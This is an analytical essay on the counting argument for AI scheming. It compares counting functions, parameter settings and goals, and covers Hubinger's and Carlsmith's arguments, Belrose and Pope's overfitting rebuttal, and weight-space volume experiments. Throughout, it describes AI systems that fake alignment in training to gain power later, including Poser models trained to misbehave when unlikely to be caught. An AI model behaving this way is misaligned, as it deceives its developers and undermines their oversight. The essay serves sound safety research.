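# What should be counted in the counting argument for AI scheming: functions, parameters or algorithms

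## The argument that schemers outnumber other systems

In AI safety research, a scheming AI performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AIs, gain power later. It seeks that power to pursue goals that extend beyond the training episode (the period whose results determine its reward in training). Much of the literature calls this deceptive alignment. The worry is that ordinary training could produce a schemer without developers intending it. A large part of the case for that worry is the counting argument, according to which far more possible systems would fake good behaviour in training than would behave well for its own sake, so training will probably produce one of the fakers. Researchers disagree about what the argument should count.

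### What training leaves open

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and a large language model can have a trillion of them. Training from scratch starts with random weights. Software runs the network on a batch of examples, scores the outputs, and calculates what small change to each weight would improve the score. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process with another batch, perhaps a million times. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Researchers call the finished network a model and, in this debate, call the score reward, whatever form it takes.

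A network's training score depends only on what it does with the training examples, so two networks can score equally well and still behave differently on other inputs. An inductive bias is whatever makes a training method favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives an example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk. A network learns to tell blue figures of one shape from red figures of another, and then the experimenter swaps the colours. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would have scored the same in training, but they now give opposite answers. Hubinger reports that the networks consistently go by colour, which is the result of inductive bias, since both rules fit the training examples equally well.

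The same problem is worse with a schemer and an honest system, because the schemer is trying to look like the honest one. If it succeeds, the two get the same score, and we could predict which to expect only by knowing SGD's inductive biases. Hubinger told his audience that these biases are poorly understood and "actually really confusing". Counting the possibilities is an attempt to judge which system is more likely despite this.

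### Functions, algorithms and parameters

Counting systems requires deciding when two systems are the same. A function is the complete table of which output goes with which input, whatever happens inside the system. For doubling a number, 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4 and so on. An algorithm is the procedure that computes the function, and writers in this debate usually picture it as a program or a circuit. The expressions x + x and 2x are two programs for the doubling function.

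Counting parameter settings can give a different result from counting functions, because several settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network has just two weights and multiplies its input by one and then the other. If each weight can be 0, 1 or 2, there are nine possible settings. Two of them double the input (1 then 2, or 2 then 1), one leaves it unchanged, one multiplies it by four, and five return zero because at least one weight is zero. The nine settings therefore yield only four functions, and the function that always returns zero is one of those four but takes up five of the nine settings.

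Both figures are correct, but they differ because they come from different measures. A measure is a rule that assigns each region of a space of possibilities a share of the total. The principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one over another, doesn't determine which measure to use. It gives "always zero" a probability of 25% when applied to functions and 56% when applied to settings.

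### Christ, Luther and Pascal

Hubinger's talk contains the best-known version of the count. He assumes training so varied and demanding that any system that does well must fully understand what its developers want. The candidates then differ in why they do what the developers want. To distinguish these reasons, he borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which the Christian God looks for humans who follow the Bible.

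Jesus Christ follows the Bible because he wants exactly what God wants. The corresponding AI, which Hubinger calls internally aligned, has the developers' goal built into it. Martin Luther follows the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says, and he would change his conduct if he found that he had misread a passage. The corresponding AI, which the talk calls corrigibly aligned, contains a pointer to what the developers want but no copy of the goal itself. Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that belief in God is a prudent bet, follows the Bible to stay out of hell, though he would rather be doing mathematics. He corresponds to the deceptively aligned system, or schemer.

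Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, since only one structure matches God exactly. There are more Luthers, because a Luther can point to the Bible in different ways, for instance by pointing to different copies of the same text. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything at all, provided he cares about it over the long term and believes that he will suffer for disobedience.

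Hubinger concludes from this that "probably you'll have to fix fewer bits to specify them in the space". A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and each choice halves the space that remains. He gives no sizes, but if Pascals filled about a thousandth of the space, specifying them would take about ten bits, and specifying a class that filled a millionth would take about twenty. A larger class needs fewer bits, so under this definition "easier to specify" and "more numerous" mean the same thing. But the number of bits, like the fraction, depends on the measure. In the two-weight network, singling out "always zero" takes two bits if one counts functions and less than one bit if one counts settings.

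Hubinger presents the count as a first pass at estimating simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple in some stated sense. The count assumes that training ends up in much the same place whatever route it takes, and he makes a separate argument for training that depends heavily on its route. He grants that schemers lose on speed, since they must work out each time that good behaviour serves their ends. His best guess is still that training leads to deception by default, but he does not know how strongly. He thinks a modest intervention might make up the gap if honest systems are ten bits behind, whereas developers might have to redesign training completely if the gap is 10,000 bits.

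### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in numbered steps in his book-length report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He assumes that the system is goal-directed, meaning that it makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. He also assumes that it is situationally aware, meaning that it knows it is an AI in training and what the training rewards, and that it scores well. The argument is only about which goal leads the system to score well.

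Besides schemers, Carlsmith considers three kinds of system that could earn that score. Suppose the training rewards a system for collecting gold coins during an episode. A "training saint" values exactly that. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" values the reward itself. A "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" values something else that happens to go very closely with collecting coins, and pursues it without any thought of the training process. The strict counting argument then runs:

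1. Systems that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to score well.
2. Schemers can score well with a very wide range of goals, as long as scheming is in fact a good strategy for reaching them. A schemer might value paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness.
3. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring systems of other kinds.
4. "So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer."

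Carlsmith's argument improves on the cruder argument that training will produce a bad goal because most possible goals are bad. The cruder argument leaves out selection by developers. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Carlsmith accepts that developers select, considers only the systems that pass that selection, and claims that most of those are still schemers.

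Carlsmith explains this inference without endorsing it. He questions the step from "more" to "SGD will select", which he reads as treating SGD as if it drew at random from a list of individual systems, each with the same chance. If SGD favours one whole class over another, the number of systems in each class is much weaker evidence of which it will select. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went to eat. There may be ten Chinese restaurants in the area for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may go to a Mexican restaurant.

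Carlsmith also shows how easily selection might overcome a large imbalance in the count. Suppose there were 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he says he made up. If each step of SGD can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps could cancel the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million. This works only if those steps remove schemers in particular. Steps that reward schemers and honest systems alike would shrink both groups and leave the ratio unchanged. The example therefore depends on SGD responding to some difference between the groups, and Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

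Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. Assuming again that scheming is a good strategy, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a system to end up a schemer and still score well. So the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some strong further reason to think that training will avoid schemers. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the idea that a system games its training to get the laboratory's staff pay rises, since that depends on one peculiar goal. But he does not turn the number into a probability, and he calls the argument "unprincipled and informal".

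Carlsmith reuses the restaurant example in his comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack both versions of the argument. This time the city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian, and nobody knows Bob's tastes. The probability that Bob picks a Chinese restaurant is about 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, and 33% if every cuisine is. Carlsmith himself calls the probability "hefty". He adds that this kind of reasoning makes sense only when there is nothing better to go on, and that good evidence about SGD's inductive biases could quickly outweigh it.

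Much of Carlsmith's overall estimate comes from something close to the hazy argument. He gives a probability of roughly 25% that a model performs well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power for itself or other AIs. This assumes that the model is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human level, and that its developers first train it to predict large amounts of data and then refine it with human feedback on varied, long-running, real-world tasks. The chance that any given AI schemes also depends on whether these conditions hold. Carlsmith thinks shorter tasks could lower the risk, as could adversarial training (deliberately searching for inputs that expose bad goals) before the model becomes situationally aware. The risk would be higher for more powerful models.

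He says he is "just pulling a number from my gut", and it plainly does not come from a strict count. Odds of anything like 2<sup>100</sup> to one would put the probability close to 1. His estimate is lower because he doubts that scheming would be a good strategy for so many different goals, and because SGD might work against schemers.

### Four candidates for "more"

Neither text makes clear what is being counted. In the talk, Hubinger asks "how many models are in each model class?", but a model could be a function, a setting of the weights or an algorithm. When a listener asked what he meant by "model space", he said he was mostly talking "either about the weight space or about the function space". He acknowledged that several weight settings can implement the same function, but thought the match between the two spaces was "pretty close". Elsewhere he defines simplicity by "the length of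 the code necessary to write that algorithm down", which is a property of programs.

Hubinger's examples do not settle what he is counting, because they fit different readings. If he is counting functions, it makes sense to have a single Christ, since roughly one table gives every input the output the developers want. It also makes sense to have many Pascals, since systems that behave the same in training can differ afterwards in countless ways. But it does not make sense to have many Luthers. Hubinger says there are many because a Luther could use any of several copies of the Bible, all so alike that the choice makes no difference. Systems that differ only in this choice would behave identically and count as one function.

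If we count weight settings, the extra Luthers are legitimate, but there should also be more than one Christ. Even the two-weight network has two settings that double its input, and a large network would have enormously many for any function it can compute. The remark that only one structure matches God's sounds most like a claim about algorithms. But x + x and 2x differ in structure and do the same thing, so counting only one Christ would require a further rule, such as counting only the shortest program for each behaviour.

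Carlsmith's examples are goals (paperclips, staples and happiness), not functions, parameter settings or algorithms. He concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and looks infinite, so it needs a measure, for which "count" is a loose stand-in. He adds that a real computer allows only finitely many parameter settings, so these could be counted literally if necessary. His statement of the strict argument leaves the method open, referring to "whatever method of counting" makes schemers the larger group.

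The choice of what to count matters because the premise about goals can be true even if the conclusion about systems is false. A thousand schemer-like goals might together take up a small fraction of the possible weight settings, while a single honest goal takes up most of the rest. Similarly, in the two-weight network, one of the four functions takes up five of the nine settings.

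## Counting functions: the parallel with overfitting

Functions are the easiest of the three to count, because a function is a table and we can calculate how many ways there are to fill it in. The AI researchers Belrose and Pope count them in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* to build a parody of the argument for scheming. They attack the step from "there are more systems of this kind" to "training will probably produce one". If that step is sound, it should give the right answer in cases where we already know the outcome.

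Their example is overfitting, which means fitting the training data while failing on new data. A network that generalizes has to give the right answers to questions outside its training set, whereas a network that overfits can give almost any answers there. One could then argue that there are "more" networks that overfit, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one. People took this seriously before deep learning took off, when researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would inevitably overfit.

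### Adding four-digit numbers

Belrose and Pope quantify the parody using an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100,000,000 possible questions. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to each question, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions, and addition is one of them. This count has about 430 million digits.

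The training set contained 992 problems. Getting those right fixes 992 entries in the table and leaves the rest free, so 19,999<sup>(100,000,000 − 992)</sup> functions still fit. The total number of functions has about 430 million digits, and requiring a fit to the training data shortens it by about 4,300 digits.

If each remaining function is equally likely, then so is each of the 19,999 possible answers to a question outside the training set, such as 1,234 + 4,321. For every remaining function that gives 5,555, there is another that gives 5,556 and agrees with it on all other questions, and the same holds for every other possible answer. Since this is true of every unseen question, a function drawn at random would get about 5,000 of the 100 million unseen sums right. Its chance of getting more than half of them right is roughly one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>. Belrose and Pope report that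 standard high-precision software could not compute a number this small.

More training data would not help. Someone who had seen the answers to all but one of the 100 million questions would still have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting the last one right. If every function gets equal weight, learning is impossible, because the answers in the training set carry no information about the rest.

But networks trained on this problem do generalize. Counting functions also implies that a larger network should generalize worse, since it can represent more functions, most of them useless on new data. Belrose and Pope, however, report that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, provided that the training settings scale properly with width. Networks can represent bad functions, since researchers have deliberately trained some that fit the training data and fail on everything else,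 so the explanation for good generalization is that SGD does not pick functions with equal probability.

### What goes wrong with indifference

In an early draft of the essay, as the AI researcher Alex Turner recalls it, Belrose and Pope blamed the failure on counting functions instead of parameters. In the published version, they blame the principle of indifference itself. This is a much broader charge, because it would also rule out equal probabilities over parameters or programs.

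They argue that the principle is appealing because of coins and dice, which people made to behave as it predicts. Even there, it works only if we describe the outcomes in the right way. A die comes to rest at some angle about each of three axes, and if all those angles were equally probable, dice would regularly balance on their corners. Describing outcomes too coarsely also fails, since any event either happens or doesn't, and treating those two outcomes as equally likely gives every event a probability of 50%.

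A problem from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, which they mention in a footnote, shows how serious the difficulty is. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick two points on the circle at random and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
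- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

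All three methods spread probability evenly, but over different things, so "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

Belrose and Pope write that this kind of problem convinces most philosophers that the principle is false. They cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who is a little more cautious in *Paradox Lost*, calling rejection "probably the dominant response" to the paradoxes. Huemer himself keeps a restricted version of the principle. He holds that if one variable explains another, we should apply indifference to the first and work out the probabilities of the second from it. Suppose somebody chose the chord by spinning a pointer twice and joining the two places where it stopped. The endpoints then explain the length, and the answer is 1/3.

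### Are goals basic enough to count?

Huemer's restriction might allow the argument for scheming while ruling out the parody. If an AI has a goal that explains its behaviour, the restriction would permit indifference over goals but not over behaviours. The argument for scheming can be made by counting goals, while the parody counts functions, which amounts to counting behaviours.

Belrose and Pope call the assumption behind this rescue goal realism. On this view, an AI has a "goal slot" whose contents one could swap without changing the machinery for pursuing goals. They favour goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns habits suited to different situations and that "goal" is our label for a pattern in the resulting behaviour. Belrose later described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", meaning that anyone who already rejects indifference doesn't need it.

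One of their reasons is that a system ready to pursue any goal has to carry a lot of information that is useless for the goal it actually has. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that evolution also trained whole organisms, yet they turned out very modular.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that knowing a system's internal objective would tell us much about its behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans, has a second network estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits, but if it searched through an enormous number of plans, they expect it would find some that fool the second network, such as having staff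 clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would have no particular reason to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgery. This is a fair warning against assuming that a system has ambitions because it uses a scoring rule. But the argument for scheming concerns systems that understand their own situation, which this planner does not.

Carlsmith objects that people plainly act on goals they represent to themselves. He might buy a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and sees how the ticket will get him there. If future AIs plan this way, their goals will explain their behaviour in much the same sense. Belrose doesn't deny that goals will describe some AIs well.

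But goal realism would not be enough to justify counting goals. Huemer's rule is to start from the most basic variable available, and goals that explain behaviour are themselves explained by the initial weights, the training data and SGD. So someone who follows Huemer should assign initial probabilities to those and derive the probabilities of goals from them, and the derived probabilities might be very uneven. Belrose and Pope can make this objection without showing that AIs lack goals.

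### Carlsmith on Bob's other habits

Carlsmith accepts that his hazy argument would once have given substantial weight to overfitting too, but he doesn't think this would have been a mistake. In his comment on the essay, he returns to Bob and the Chinese restaurants. Bob's city also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob played golf in some of his free time last week. If we had guessed from the number of venues, we would have wrongly guessed that he went to the cinema. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant much.

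If we had instead seen Bob in another city, hunting out one of its few Mexican restaurants, we would have learned something about his taste in food. Similarly, SGD's success in avoiding overfitting counts against scheming only if the bias responsible also works against schemers. Carlsmith asks what that bias could be. It might favor systems that behave similarly in training and on new data, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. It might favor simplicity, but that could help schemers, since they are free to have very simple goals.

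The addition example supports him here. About two trillion functions add correctly everywhere except on a single question outside the training set, while only one is always right. A test on a few thousand new sums would expose a function that answers at random, but would almost certainly miss one with a single error. Concluding from their number that such functions are likely would be the same bad inference again. But a schemer resembles them more than it resembles a random guesser, because it behaves well on anything like its training and badly only when it has a real chance of gaining power. Good results on ordinary tests are therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming.

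Belrose and Pope suggest a bias that might work against both. Networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue that it could get away with misbehaving. This is the right kind of answer to Carlsmith, but a useful language model must also react sharply to small cues, since adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer. The bias can't be strong enough to prevent that, and the essay doesn't estimate how much it would hinder a schemer.

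A later commenter cites an experiment that bears more directly on goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. An astronomical number of strange policies would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. So a goal can be easy to instil even when there are many unwanted alternatives. But this agent was much too simple to understand that it was in training, so it could not have schemed whatever its goal was.

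Carlsmith also asks what should replace indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, a probability of about one in 1,000 seems a sensible starting point for any particular resident, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. Belrose and Pope's explanation of why indifference works for dice doesn't cover this case. Larks, another commenter, asks whether people are good at dividing everyday possibilities into roughly equal options, a skill that might fail with SGD.

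That seems the best explanation. In the murder case, the obvious unit to count is the resident, and we know enough about people to doubt that one resident is a trillion times more likely than another to be the killer. With an AI's possible goals, it isn't clear where one goal ends and the next begins. We also don't know enough to doubt that one goal is a trillion times more likely than another, since the addition example shows that training can favour one possibility over another by a factor far larger than that.

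### From a bad argument to 0.1%

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". "Spontaneously" excludes cases where somebody deliberately trains an AI to scheme.

Refuting the counting argument isn't enough to justify this number. Someone who thought scheming 10% likely for other reasons, and then learned that the counting argument fails, should still think it 10% likely. Lowering that to 0.1% takes evidence that is about 110 times more likely to appear if AIs won't scheme than if they will. Belrose and Pope give their positive evidence only briefly. Besides the bias towards gradual change, they say that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with a schemer's long chains of reasoning. They also say that isolated parts of the brain don't scheme.

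The essay leaves out other arguments for scheming. Carlsmith's report describes two that depend on the path training takes. In one, a system picks up a long-term goal before it understands its training, and starts to scheme once it does. Many different goals could lead to scheming this way, so the argument still relies partly on counting, but it doesn't require SGD to select from all possible goals at once.

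Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, agrees that both the strict and the hazy arguments are weak, but he objects to calling them "no evidence". He thinks it is too early for such confidence about future systems, and finds it more plausible that flawed training would reward AIs for scheming. Belrose replies that "no evidence" fairly describes a negligible amount. That is reasonable for the strict argument, since its counterpart for functions is wrong by a factor with millions of digits. The hazy argument is far more modest, and one failure does not show that it is worthless. Networks have avoided overfitting on many tasks, but if a single bias explains all those successes, they provide little more evidence about scheming than one success would.

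Another defence, from one commenter, is that most goals differ from human values on every reasonable measure, so the choice of measure hardly matters. But somebody has to decide which measures are reasonable, and Bertrand's problem returns if we treat those measures as equally credible. A claim about the measure that training actually follows would be more useful, but it would need evidence about networks. Even if most goals differ from human values on that measure, it does not follow that an AI would scheme, because it could want something slightly different from what people want and pursue it openly.

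Rarity is also a poor guide to what a selective process will find. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting possible minds to the creationist argument that evolution could never find a working protein because nearly all possible proteins are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random. For example, the proteins behind red and green colour vision are about 96% similar. The comparison is a good answer to people who infer doom from the number of possible minds, but it is less effective against Carlsmith's argument, which allows for selection from the start.

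### Was anyone counting functions?

Hubinger replies to the parody in the comments, saying that he would never count functions. He agrees that doing so is unsound, precisely because it predicts overfitting, and says that his own arguments concern parameters or algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, calls the comparison with overfitting a strawman. He notes that people who make these arguments usually talk about "bits" and "complexity", which suggests that they mean something other than a plain list of functions.

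Belrose and Pope reply that Hubinger's talk, with its one Christ and many Pascals, does appear to assume roughly equal probabilities. Belrose thinks the argument most naturally counts functions, grouped by the goals they correspond to. She considers the versions that count other things weaker, so she thinks the essay addresses the strongest form of the argument.

The talk gives each side some support. Hubinger measured simplicity in bits, but his answer to the listener who asked about "model space" allowed for functions as well as weights, so Belrose and Pope could reasonably read him as counting functions. Greenblatt himself finds the written versions of the argument "very hand wavy" and thinks readers would have to reconstruct much of it to make progress.

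Belrose's mention of grouping by goals does expose a gap in the parody, though. One goal may correspond to a handful of functions and another to trillions, so weighting goals equally is different from weighting functions equally. The calculation for addition weights functions equally, so it doesn't directly refute a count of goals. But Hubinger accepts that a good theory of what networks learn must at least predict that they generalize. Anyone who counts something other than functions therefore needs a measure on which a network that has seen 992 sums will probably get new ones right, and must then show that schemers outnumber honest systems on that same measure.

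## Counting parameters: how much weight space each behaviour fills

An alternative to counting functions is to count settings of the weights, since SGD adjusts the weights. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Turner calls the published version weaker than the draft, which attributed the error to counting functions. Readers of the published version have to work out for themselves why the principle of indifference fails for functions in particular.

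Belrose replies that indifference is wrong for parameter settings too. She thinks the correct calculation uses the distribution from which the training software draws a network's starting weights. She wouldn't call this a counting argument, because it doesn't appeal to indifference, though she allows that the disagreement "could be terminological".

Her proposal deals with Bertrand's problem because it uses a specified distribution for drawing the weights. But that distribution describes networks before training. To apply it to the trained networks in dispute, we have to assume that SGD chooses among the networks that fit the data roughly as a random draw would. Researchers have spent years testing that assumption.

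### A neuron with 27 settings

We can count every parameter setting of a very small artificial neuron. Suppose it has two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings, which produce 13 different functions. "Always 0" has 12 settings, "always 1" has four, and the other 11 functions have one each, including AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

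The parameter-function map assigns each setting its function. Here it assigns far more settings to some functions than to others, which makes learning possible. Suppose the training data give the answer 0 for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and leave out (1,1). Only "always 0" and AND fit. If we count functions, the odds between them are even, so the training data provide no information about the missing answer. If we count settings, the odds are 12 to 1 in favour of "always 0", so a setting drawn at random from those that fit will output 0 for (1,1) about 92% of the time.

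For any network, the chance of drawing a particular function, given that the network fits the data, is that function's share of weight space divided by the combined share of all the functions that fit.

But allowing only the values −1, 0 and 1 is itself a choice of measure. If each of the three numbers is instead drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, "always 0" fills 13 times as much weight space as AND. If w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> can range from −10 to 10 while b stays between −1 and 1, it fills 661 times as much. A function that fills a large share of weight space also isn't necessarily the one the developer wants. With the original three values, a developer who wanted AND would get "always 0" in 12 draws out of 13.

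### Networks that fit the data and fail

Real networks also have good and bad solutions that fit the same data. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) deliberately produced bad solutions by rewarding a network both for right answers on its training set and for wrong answers on a separate set of examples.

In one task, the network had to sort points on a spiral into two classes. The spoiled networks got nearly all the training points right but scored under 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%. The researchers found spoiled networks close to every point they checked along SGD's path. In another task, recognizing house numbers in photographs, both kinds of network had perfect training scores, but the spoiled one got 28.2% of new images right and the ordinary one 97.1%.

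Huang and colleagues argue that SGD misses these networks because they occupy so little weight space. They moved each finished network's weights in 3,000 random directions and measured how far they could go before the training score got noticeably worse. They could go further from the good networks. With so many weights, a small difference in width makes a very large difference in volume. One network they trained had 269,722 weights, and in a space with that many dimensions, a region that is 1% narrower in every direction has about 10<sup>1,177</sup> times less volume.

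They also trained one network design with 13 different methods, two of which didn't use gradients. All 13 generalized far better than a simple linear model, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the network's design and not from SGD.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports a similar result for two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. Networks trained with extra, wrongly labelled examples ended up in much smaller regions of weight space than networks trained without them. The difference was noticeable even when the mislabelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original training set.

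### Random draws against SGD

If volume explains why SGD finds good networks, then a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data should do about as well as one found by SGD. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether it does.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that a randomly initialized network is many orders of magnitude more likely to compute some functions than others, and that the likely ones have short descriptions. *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, a blog post about this line of research, adds that the kind of random initialization seems to matter little. Mingard and colleagues presented evidence in 2021 that SGD finds functions in roughly the proportions that drawing weights at random would give. Chiang and colleagues tested this most directly in 2022 by guessing weights until a network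 fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, the guessed network generalized about as well as a trained one.

Peleg and Hein got the opposite result in 2024. With up to 32 training examples, their randomly drawn networks did worse than networks trained with SGD. But in 2026 Yang and colleagues, working with much larger training sets, estimated that typical networks that fit the data often match or beat those trained with carefully tuned SGD.

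Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either −1 or 1. The basic model has 75,958 weights, so there are 2<sup>75,958</sup> settings, and each counts equally. Guessing would almost never hit a setting that fits hundreds of examples. Instead, they ran a random walk through the settings that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how common each combination is. Their results for handwritten digits, using the basic model, were:

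| Training examples | Accuracy of a typical random network that fits | Accuracy with SGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

There are ten digits, so a function drawn at random from those that fit the training examples would get about 10% of new images right, however many examples there were. A random setting of the weights that fits 600 training examples gets 75% right. Counting settings, unlike counting functions, therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise here.

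SGD still has a bias of its own, since it does better than the random draw in every row. The gap between them also doesn't always shrink. On pictures of clothing, the basic model's gap fell from 24.6 points to 7.3, then rose slightly to 8.4. These networks are tiny compared with modern language models, and nobody knows whether the gap would matter for a property as subtle as scheming.

Pakman and colleagues also warn against treating volume as the basic explanation. Whether a region "generalizes well" depends on which new data we test it with, so they prefer to say that simple functions fill more of the space, and that networks generalize well when the right answer is simple. They cite 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues, which found that pushing networks towards chaotic behaviour weakens this bias towards simple functions and makes the networks generalize worse.

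In these experiments, "simple" describes a network's whole pattern of outputs, and researchers have to choose how to measure that simplicity. A participant in *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online discussion of the research, sees nothing special about the measure used and expects that other measures might predict equally well which functions fill large parts of the space. A schemer's goal might be simple (say, making as many paperclips as possible) while its pattern of outputs is extremely complicated, so a bias towards simple patterns of outputs doesn't show that a simple goal takes up a lot of weight space.

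### The space around one trained network

For larger networks, researchers can't survey the whole weight space, but they can try to measure the region around one trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move a trained network's weights in random directions until its behaviour changes by more than a small set amount. They use those distances to estimate the local volume, their term for the chance that randomly drawn starting weights would land in that region.

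For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. Training wasn't necessarily unlikely to produce Pythia, because every other network that predicts text as well may be just as rare, and only their relative rarity matters.

The absolute numbers are also doubtful. If a region is shaped like a pancake, nearly all random directions reach its edge quickly, and the estimate is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by searching more in the flatter directions, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

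They also used Huang and colleagues' method to spoil an image classifier, which ended up with a smaller local volume than an ordinary classifier. However, the spoiled network had the larger volume for much of training, until it started to overfit at around 30,000 steps.

Scherlis and Belrose think SGD probably doesn't sample networks exactly in proportion to volume. They find it more plausible that volume determines how often training ends up in one region instead of another, but not where it stops within the region. They also suggest that the training method can change the measure. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, rescales its steps in a way that partly cancels the unevenness of the map from weights to functions. On their account, a method that cancelled it completely would reduce training error quickly but generalize badly.

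EleutherAI, the research group where both worked, later tested how useful local volume is. It didn't find that extra layers and larger starting weights led to smaller volumes, which it had expected because earlier work by Teney and colleagues suggested that they give more complex functions. It also trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Networks with one activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's total into its output) learned the general rule more often than networks with another, though their volumes were similar. Local volume can be used to tell a badly overfitted network from a good one, but it doesn't reliably predict what training will produce.

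### How much space would schemers fill?

Nobody appears to have measured the share of weight space that schemers fill. The closest experiment is in *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024), which built 324 pairs of language models that choose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair always behaves well, and the other was deliberately trained to misbehave when it is unlikely to be caught.

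EleutherAI added random noise to the weights of some of these models and measured how much their behaviour changed. The group had thought that a model doing deep strategic reasoning might be more fragile, which would mean a smaller local volume. But on average, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones. The difference was too unreliable to identify the misaligned models, and the group dropped the approach.

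This is slight evidence against the idea that deceptive behaviour needs an unusually delicate setting of the weights. But these models misbehave because somebody trained them to, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary training would lead to deceptive behaviour.

A deeper problem with local volume is that it describes the space around one network, while the argument for scheming concerns all schemers together. The toy neuron shows how much these can differ if it has ten inputs instead of two. Every number is still −1, 0 or 1, and the neuron is trained to output 0 whenever at most one input is 1. This covers 11 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and 60,073 settings fit. "Always 0" takes up 7,168 of them. Each of the remaining 52,905 settings computes a different function, which outputs 1 somewhere outside the training data. "Always 0" is therefore thousands of times larger than any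 single rival, but a random draw from the settings that fit will produce it only 12% of the time.

An honest system could likewise fill far more space than any particular schemer but much less than all schemers combined. More training can quickly change these proportions. Also training the neuron on the 45 inputs that contain exactly two 1s eliminates every rival to "always 0". This works because those inputs expose the rivals, but developers may have trouble finding inputs that would expose a schemer.

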